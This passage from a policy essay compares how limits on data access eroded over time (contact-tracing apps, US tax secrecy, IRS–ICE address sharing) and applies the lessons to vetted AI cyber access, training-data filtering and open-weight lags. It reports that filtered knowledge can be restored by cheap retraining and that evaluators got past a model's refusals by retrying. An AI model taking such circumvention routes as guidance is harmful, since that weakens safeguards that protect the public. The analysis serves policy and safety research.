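Balakrishnan may well have meant what he first said, but his promise failed because nobody had checked it against a general police power. The Gummersbach court used the same kind of power to get round Germany's first restriction on toll data. Germany's parliament responded by barring police access, whereas Singapore's wrote it into law. The public outcry led to narrower police access than before, but did not restore the original promise.

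### Australia's criminal penalties

Australia based its COVIDSafe app on TraceTogether's technology, including a central store for the contact records that infected users uploaded. But it passed a special law in May 2020, within weeks of the launch. Anyone who collected, used or disclosed the app's data for a purpose the law did not permit could go to prison for up to five years.

Australia's law allowed the app's data to be used for contact tracing, running the system, producing some anonymous statistics and investigating breaches of the law. Police could not use the data to investigate ordinary crimes, and the law, like Germany's toll act, overrode other laws that might have let them. It also made it a crime to force someone to use the app, for example by refusing to let them into a shop, and required the government to delete the central data store once the app was no longer needed.

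Despite the penalties, some Australian intelligence agencies picked up COVIDSafe data by accident while collecting other material. Their watchdog reported this in November 2020 and found no evidence that the agencies had decrypted or used the data.

Western Australia shows what might have happened without the law. The state had its own app, SafeWA, which people used to check in at shops and restaurants. The state government had said the records were for contact tracing, but no special law protected them. Police obtained them for two investigations, one into the murder of a former motorcycle gang leader. Police would not agree to stop, because they had the legal power to obtain the records and a serious crime to solve. In June 2021 the state parliament banned them from using the records.

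A legal ban still depends on officials following it. German law barred police from using Covid check-in records, yet in late 2021 police in Mainz got the details of 21 restaurant visitors from the Luca app through the local health office. The police were looking for witnesses to a fatal fall. Prosecutors later admitted they had no legal basis for this.

The comparison with Western Australia suggests that the COVIDSafe law worked, but its penalties were easier to uphold because police had little reason to want the app's data, which was nearly worthless. By the time the government closed the app in August 2022, it had cost more than A$21 million and found only two infected people and 17 close contacts that human contact tracers had missed.

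### How the Apple–Google system worked

Apple and Google released a different system in May 2020 for health authorities to build into their own apps. It warned people about contacts without telling the authorities who had met whom:

1. Each day, the phone generated and stored a random number, called a key.
2. It used the key to calculate 144 short codes, one for each ten minutes of the day. Anyone with the key could recalculate all the codes, but nobody could work backwards from a code to the key.
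3. The phone broadcast the current code over Bluetooth. Phones nearby stored it for about two weeks with the time and the signal strength, a rough guide to distance.
4. A user who tested positive received confirmation from the health authority. They could then choose to upload their daily keys from the previous two weeks.
5. Every other phone regularly downloaded these keys, recalculated the codes and looked for them among those it had stored.
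6. If the phone found a match that was close enough and lasted long enough, it warned its owner.

The central server held only random keys that infected users had uploaded, so police who seized it would have learned nothing about who had met whom.

TraceTogether also kept its contact records on phones until someone tested positive. But Singapore's health ministry had issued the codes and kept the means to decode them. An investigator with police access to a phone and the ministry's help could in principle turn the phone's records into a list of people. In the Apple–Google system, nobody had a register that linked codes to names.

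The design prevented anyone from searching a whole population's contacts, but an investigator could still have proved a single meeting by seizing both people's phones and checking whether each had stored the other's codes. The protection against mass searches also depended on careful engineering. In 2021 researchers found that Android phones were copying the codes into a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. Google said it was fixing the fault.

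### What the design cost health authorities

Health officials gave up a lot of information. They could not see who had received a warning, so they could not phone those people, ask about symptoms or check that they were isolating. They also could not use the contact records to work out where people were infecting one another. A human contact tracer could ask whether a wall had separated two people, but the phone could only measure signal strength.

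Britain and France wanted central systems at first. But Apple restricted how other apps could use Bluetooth in the background. In tests, the British health service's app detected only 4% of nearby iPhones, compared with 75% of Android phones. Britain abandoned the app in June 2020 and adopted the Apple–Google system for England and Wales. France kept its central app and complained that Apple would not lift the restriction.

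The benefits were still considerable. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Wymant and colleagues estimated that the app in England and Wales prevented about 284,000 to 594,000 infections in its first three months, depending on the method. It is hard to know how much better a central system would have done, because people might have been less willing to install it.

In April 2021 Apple and Google also blocked an expansion of the app. The British government wanted it to ask infected users to upload the list of places where they had checked in, but the companies' terms barred apps that used their system from collecting location data. Health officials had a sensible reason for the change, and it would have relied on users' consent, but it was also a typical first step in function creep. Two private companies held the limit against an elected government, much as Anthropic later tried to do with the Pentagon.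 They succeeded because Britain had no other way to get a working app onto iPhones. The companies could also have changed the rules themselves with a software update.

AI companies can copy only part of this design. A developer that keeps no record of users' requests leaves nothing for other agencies to search, but it is also less likely to notice an attack that customers spread over many requests.

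| | TraceTogether | COVIDSafe | Apple–Google in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could identify an infected user's contacts | Health ministry | State health officials | Nobody centrally |
| Main limit on police use | A promise, then a list of serious crimes | A ban with up to five years in prison | No central contact records |
| Known police use | At least one murder investigation | None | None |
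| Closed | February 2023 | August 2022 | April 2023 |

None of these contact-tracing systems lasted more than about three years, whereas Eurodac had been running for 12 years before police could search it. TraceTogether shows that a promised limit can fail quickly. COVIDSafe and the Apple–Google system closed too soon to show whether their limits would have lasted. Officials also had less reason to build new uses around them because everyone expected the emergency to end.

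### Tax secrecy after Watergate

Section 6103 of the US tax code, which limits the disclosure of tax returns, has been under pressure for half a century. Before 1976 the president could largely decide who saw returns. After Watergate exposed the Nixon administration's abuse of taxpayers' information, Congress made all tax returns and related data confidential unless a statute allows disclosure. This moved the power to make exceptions from the president to Congress.

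Congress has used that power often. The law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share data with state tax officials and agencies that collect child support. In 1982 Congress made access easier for federal criminal investigators, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it added terrorism investigations. Later exceptions help officials check eligibility for health insurance subsidies and student aid. Many of the additions are reasonable, but together they have made the IRS a source of information for much of the government.

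Officials who deliberately and unlawfully disclose tax data can go to prison for up to five years, the same maximum as in Maryland's genealogy law. In 2024 a judge gave the full five years to Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor who had leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people.

### Addresses for immigration enforcement

Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and the IRS had long kept their information confidential. In April 2025 it agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The agencies relied on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax.

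Under that exception, an agency must send a request that gives the person's name and address, the law it is investigating under and why the information would help. Being in the country unlawfully is not in itself a crime, but deliberately staying more than 90 days after a final deportation order can be. ICE could therefore describe its requests as part of criminal investigations, although an address is just as useful for finding and deporting someone without charging them.

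An agency that wants a taxpayer's address from the IRS must first provide an address for that person. This makes it harder to use the IRS as a directory, because investigators must already know something about the person. The IRS weakened this requirement in July 2025, when it began to process requests for up to 1.28 million people with a system that accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postal code. By the time a judge intervened, the IRS had sent ICE 47,289 records, about 3.7% of that maximum. Raymond (2026) reports these figures in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*.

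The judge blocked the policy in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025) found that the IRS had violated section 6103, had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier policy of strict confidentiality, and had not considered the people who had relied on that policy. American administrative law thus gave the old assurance some legal force of its own, which Singapore's promise lacked. An agency may still change such a policy, but it has to give good reasons.

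While the government appealed, the IRS admitted to the court that it had disclosed addresses without checking that ICE's requests met the legal requirements, including when the address ICE supplied was clearly deficient (Bloomberg Law, *U.S. District Court Finds IRS Violated Confidentiality Laws by Sharing Taxpayer Addresses*, 2026).

### Two appeals court rulings

Another group of plaintiffs had challenged the agreement itself and lost. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that they were unlikely to succeed because the statute plainly allows, and in fact requires, the IRS to disclose an address after a valid request. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the law gives extra protection to what taxpayers themselves report, but for this exception it expressly excludes names and addresses from that category.

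On 8 September a different panel of the same court upheld the November order against the IRS. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the system "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". The government complained that the ruling hindered law enforcement, and Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The order is a preliminary injunction, so the panel decided only that the policy probably breaks the law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

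The two rulings are compatible because ICE may ask for addresses but has to make a proper request for each person. As with wiretaps, the main restraint may be the work each request takes. If ICE could easily produce a million valid requests, section 6103 might offer immigrants little protection.

The criminal penalty did not prevent the disclosures. It deters someone like Littlejohn, who acts alone and against orders, much better than it deters staff who follow a procedure their agency has approved. The Justice Department would have to charge those staff and prove that they broke the law deliberately, but it was defending the policy in court. People whose addresses the IRS shared can sue for damages, but the government has a defence if it misread the law in good faith.

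The injunction stopped the IRS from sending more addresses under the policy, but ICE had already received tens of thousands. A court can order an agency not to use such information, but it is hard to check whether officers have already acted on an address or copied it into another file.

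## Which ways of enforcing a limit resisted drift

Congress loosened American tax secrecy within six years of creating it, and Singapore's promise about contact tracing data lasted about two months. The table sorts the main cases by how long each limit lasted before someone first widened or breached it. "At most" means an earlier change is possible.

| First limit | Time to first widening | Route | Who pushed | Enforcement | Restored? |
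|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German toll data for billing only | Before the toll began | Court's reinterpretation | Criminal investigators | Statute with a gap | Yes, in 2004, and it has held for 22 years |
| Anthropic's Glasswing, about 50 partners (2026) | 56 days | Planned expansion | Anthropic | Invitation, monitoring | Tightened briefly by the US government |
| TraceTogether for the virus only (2020) | About 2 months | General police power | Police | Promise | Partly, by a list of crimes |
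| OpenAI's cyber pilot (2026) | 68 days | Planned expansion | OpenAI | Vetting, monitoring | No |
| Maryland's licences for DNA genealogy (2021) | About a year | Officials never issued them | Health department | Statute without a budget | No |
| GEDmatch for murder and rape only (2018) | 13 months at most | Owner's exception | Police and owner | Terms of service | Partly, by opt-in |
| US Justice Department's genealogy policy (2019) | 3 years | Quiet breach | FBI | Internal policy | No |
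| Australian phone records for 22 agencies (2015) | 3 years at most | Older law | Councils and others | List of agencies | Promised in 2023 |
| US tax secrecy (1976) | 6 years at most | Open amendment | Congress | Statute, prison terms | No |
| UK DNA database, convicted people only (1995) | 6 years | Open amendment | Government, after lost prosecutions | Duty to destroy | Partly, in 2012 |
| Google's weapons pledge (2018) | About 7 years | Open withdrawal | Google | Promise | No |
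| Section 702 searches with a specific reason (2008) | About 8 years | Quiet breach | FBI staff | Internal rules | Largely, from 2021 |
| Eurodac for asylum claims only (2003) | 12 years | Open amendment | EU leaders and Commission | Statute | No |
| US bank reports for crime, tax and regulation (1970) | 10 to 19 years | Open amendment | Congress | Statute, details left to the Treasury | No |
| US wiretaps for listed crimes (1968) | 18 years at most | Open amendment | Congress | List, judge, exclusion of evidence | No |
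| Anthropic's last two limits on the Pentagon (2025) | None in 11 months | Pentagon changed supplier | Pentagon | Contract | Not applicable |
| COVIDSafe for contact tracing only (2020) | None in 27 months | | | Ban with prison terms | Not applicable |
| Apple–Google contact tracing (2020) | None in about 3 years | | | Design | Not applicable |

Legislators usually loosened statutes publicly, while organizations loosened their internal policies more quietly, and outsiders learned of it later from auditors, journalists or a court case. When a limit was restored, the pressure nearly always came from someone other than the people it restricted, such as a court, a parliament or angry members of the public.

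The eighteen cases differ too much to show how long a typical limit lasts. The time measured for Google starts with a public pledge, while for Eurodac it starts with a working database. Three of the systems closed or lost their customer before anyone could know whether the limit would have lasted.

The ranking below relies more on comparisons within cases than on the times in the table, because these comparisons hold a good deal constant. Germany's first ban on other uses of toll data failed, but a version with one more sentence has held through several murder cases. Police in Western Australia obtained check-in records that no special law protected, but Australian police never got the COVIDSafe data, which had such protection. Britain destroyed its DNA samples but kept most of the profiles.

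### The designs, from strongest to weakest

| Design | A case where it held | A case where it gave way | In AI access today |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that cannot perform the forbidden use | Apple–Google phones produced no central list of contacts | Android logs exposed codes to some preinstalled apps | Small research models only |
| Destruction of the material | Nobody can retest Britain's old DNA samples | Eurodac once erased the prints of people found staying illegally, and now keeps them for five years | Partial, through filtered training data |
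| Absolute ban in law | German toll data | Police in Mainz obtained Covid check-in records despite a ban | Bans appear only in company rules |
| Logged, audited and published counts | FBI searches for Americans fell by 99% | Annual wiretap counts did not stop a nearly fourteenfold rise by 2015 | Companies keep logs but publish no counts |
| Prior authorisation | British police made only 39 familial DNA searches in a year | Judges refused 44 of about 73,000 wiretap applications | Companies mostly approve users, not uses |
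| Expiry dates | Critics won new limits on Section 702 in 2018 and 2024 | Collection continued after the law lapsed | Approvals have no general end date |
| Exclusion of evidence | British prosecutors lost two DNA matches | An Idaho judge admitted evidence from a search that broke the rules | No counterpart |
| Lists | Singapore's list narrowed a general police power | The longest paragraph of the US wiretap list grew from 13 sections to 89 | Both cyber programmes list permitted uses |
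| Internal policy | The FBI took intercepted messages out of its default search | The FBI broke the genealogy policy | Both companies' programme rules |
| Terms of service | Apple and Google kept location data out of a British app | Genealogists viewed opted-out GEDmatch profiles | Usage policies and model licences |

The designs that best resisted drift work even when the people in charge want to cross the limit. Britain destroyed its old DNA samples, so a minister who wanted new tests would have to collect millions of new swabs. Under weaker designs, someone with a good reason and a serious crime to solve can cross the limit just by deciding that the rule should not apply this time.

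The middle of the ranking is much less certain. Audited counts rank above prior authorisation because FBI searches fell, but publishing the counts probably did little by itself. Lawyers from outside the FBI also read the reasons for individual searches, and a court could demand changes. Approvers rarely refuse requests, so prior authorisation seems to restrain people mostly through the work of preparing each one. Automating the application process could remove that restraint even if the rule stayed the same.

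Exclusion of evidence can also backfire, as it did when the two lost matches helped persuade Parliament to expand the British database.

Terms of service resisted drift least, although they worked well for Apple and Google, which could keep a non-compliant app off people's phones. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Apple and Google's position than GEDmatch was, because they can see most requests and cut off a customer. This gives them more control over users than the label "terms of service" suggests, but the terms don't stop the companies from loosening their own rules.

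Proposals for tighter access often have the same gap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would restrict the most capable systems to hosted services with identity checks, logging and revocation, so that someone is accountable for every use. OpenAI and Anthropic already do most of this for their vetted users. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary.

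The easiest improvement would be for companies to publish how many users they reject, remove and catch breaking the rules, and to let an outsider check the figures. They already hold most of the data. Approvals could also expire whenever a much more capable model comes out.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Researchers and journalists write about function creep when it happens, but rarely about databases that have kept to their original purpose. Even Germany's ban on reusing toll data is well known mainly because politicians kept trying to lift it. The cases above come from this literature, so they probably make limits look more fragile than they are.

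Secrecy creates an error in the other direction by hiding some breaches. The public learned about the FBI's search of MyHeritage through a murder prosecution, and similar searches that led nowhere may never come to light. It is hard to tell which error is larger, so the record cannot support a claim such as "most limits fail".

A more serious problem for the ranking is that some designs near the top may owe their position to weak demand for what they protected. Australian police had little use for COVIDSafe data. British police mostly needed DNA profiles, which they kept when the samples were destroyed. The Apple–Google system closed after three years with no known attempt by police to use it. The toll ban is the main exception, because ministers and investigators badly wanted the data and could cite murder cases as a reason to allow access.

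Some widening was also justified. Few people would object to adding chemical weapons to the wiretap list, and Anthropic's first 50 partners could not have repaired the world's software by themselves. A short time in the first table is therefore not always a failure. Expansion is less worrying when someone outside the organisation could have refused it and the original safeguards still apply. Glasswing's June expansion did poorly on the first condition because Anthropic alone decided on it.

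### Can a developer remove a dangerous capability?

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is the closest AI equivalent to destroying the DNA samples. It matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their other safeguards.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026. As Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It then removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

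The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to write an exploit that could run any code an attacker chose. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version.

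The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still write most of the exploits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, released in July, had succeeded on only 33.3%. Three months of general improvement added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. Exploit writing is largely programming, so any model that programs well can probably do it.

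Moonshot also defended the release by saying that it did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This limit is relative to competitors, so it loosens whenever they improve.

Knowledge of biology seems easier to separate. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the main training set. The models did much worse on questions related to biological weapons and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as many as earlier methods withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the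 request.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this filter with ten thousand steps of training would cost less than $100 in computing. In a similar experiment, they trained models on protein sequences but left out viral proteins. Performance fell on viral proteins and barely changed on others, but further training restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model.

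In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got better results by actively suppressing knowledge during training. Using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, they found that an attacker needed over 20 times as much further training data to recover it as after filtering alone. If the cost of attacking the protein models rose by the same factor, from $80 to about $1,600, it would stop very few serious attackers.

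Filtering knowledge out of a model is easier to reverse than destroying a DNA sample. Police cannot replace a destroyed sample without the person it came from, but restoring a model's missing knowledge takes only a suitable dataset and some rented chips. Filtering should work better on a closed model, because the developer can refuse to let customers retrain it.

Maiwald and colleagues also describe a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters. The developer can then give trusted users the full model and everyone else a version with those parameters deleted. Someone who got past the public version's safeguards would find much less dangerous knowledge in it, unlike with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

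### How long before open-weight models catch up

People whom an AI company turns away can often get the same capabilities from an open-weight model within months, whereas police who wanted to search Eurodac could not expect anyone else to publish a copy of the database.

The UK's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry reached a similar estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3, scored 160, while Claude Mythos Preview had scored 165 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). About half a year after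 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at hacking.

Estimates of general ability mostly show a shorter lag. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind.

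An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag. All of these figures also measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available, although its developer may have had the capability earlier.

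Even the longest estimate is under a year, while Eurodac's first limit lasted 12 years. An access scheme therefore cannot protect one capability for long, but it can give defenders a head start as long as the closed models keep improving, as they have so far. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, released months earlier, had never succeeded.

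Attackers would gain little if OpenAI relaxed its rules for a model that open-weight rivals had already matched, but relaxing them for its newest model could waste the whole head start. The schemes could also keep identity documents and usage records after the danger that justified collecting them has passed.

Some dangerous tools have no access restrictions. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. American policy also leaves open models largely unrestricted. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in 2026 but decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

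### Withdrawal and refusal

Hosted AI models have an advantage over the older systems because the developer can withdraw a model at once, as Anthropic did in June. By contrast, when a judge stopped the American tax authority from sending more addresses to immigration officers, the officers still had the ones they had already received. Withdrawing a model can't undo an exploit that a customer has already written, but it stops the customer from using the model to write another.

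A model can also refuse requests. A fingerprint database returns a match to anyone with a valid login, whereas OpenAI's general GPT-5.6 Sol carries out very few requests for advanced attack techniques. Refusal is a little like requiring prior authorisation for every request, and it costs almost nothing each time. But the developer decides what the model refuses, and trusted access programmes exist to reduce those refusals. Refusals offer even less protection in an open-weight model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI tried again until it complied.

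### Do tight gates concentrate power?

Critics object that vetted access lets a few companies, and the governments that can pressure them, decide who may use the best tools. Mozilla's report cites a Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand and farmers in East Africa who diagnose crop disease on their phones. "None of them asked permission," Mozilla's technology chief writes. These examples are good reasons to keep most models open, but they are weak evidence about models that can write exploits, because a speech model doesn't help anyone commit burglary or bioterrorism.

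A more direct argument is that open models help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old code that rarely gets a security review. Volunteers who maintain such code may not have the accreditation or employer needed to pass a vetting programme.

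Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety group, says Delangue's claim is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital takes longer.

Events since the release of GLM-5.3 give some support to each side. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April, since GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level without an obvious disaster. A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. Lambert still largely holds this view, but nervously, and now expects an expensive period of repairs. Defenders had used Mythos Preview for months before GLM-5.3 arrived, so the effects of GLM-5.3 are a poor guide to what an open release in April would have done.

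Supporters of vetting reply that it can favour defenders if access widens in a sensible order. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes starting with the makers of operating systems and security products, whose repairs protect everyone else, then adding smaller operators of critical systems. More defenders could join as others fix the existing flaws. Glasswing has roughly followed this order.

This answers the complaint about defenders well, provided access widens before open-weight models give attackers the same tools. It answers the complaint about power much less well, because somebody still chooses who goes first. In June the US government made that choice and let only American organisations back. An outside body could set the rules, as Shevlane suggested, and could also hear appeals, but for now the companies mostly decide for themselves.
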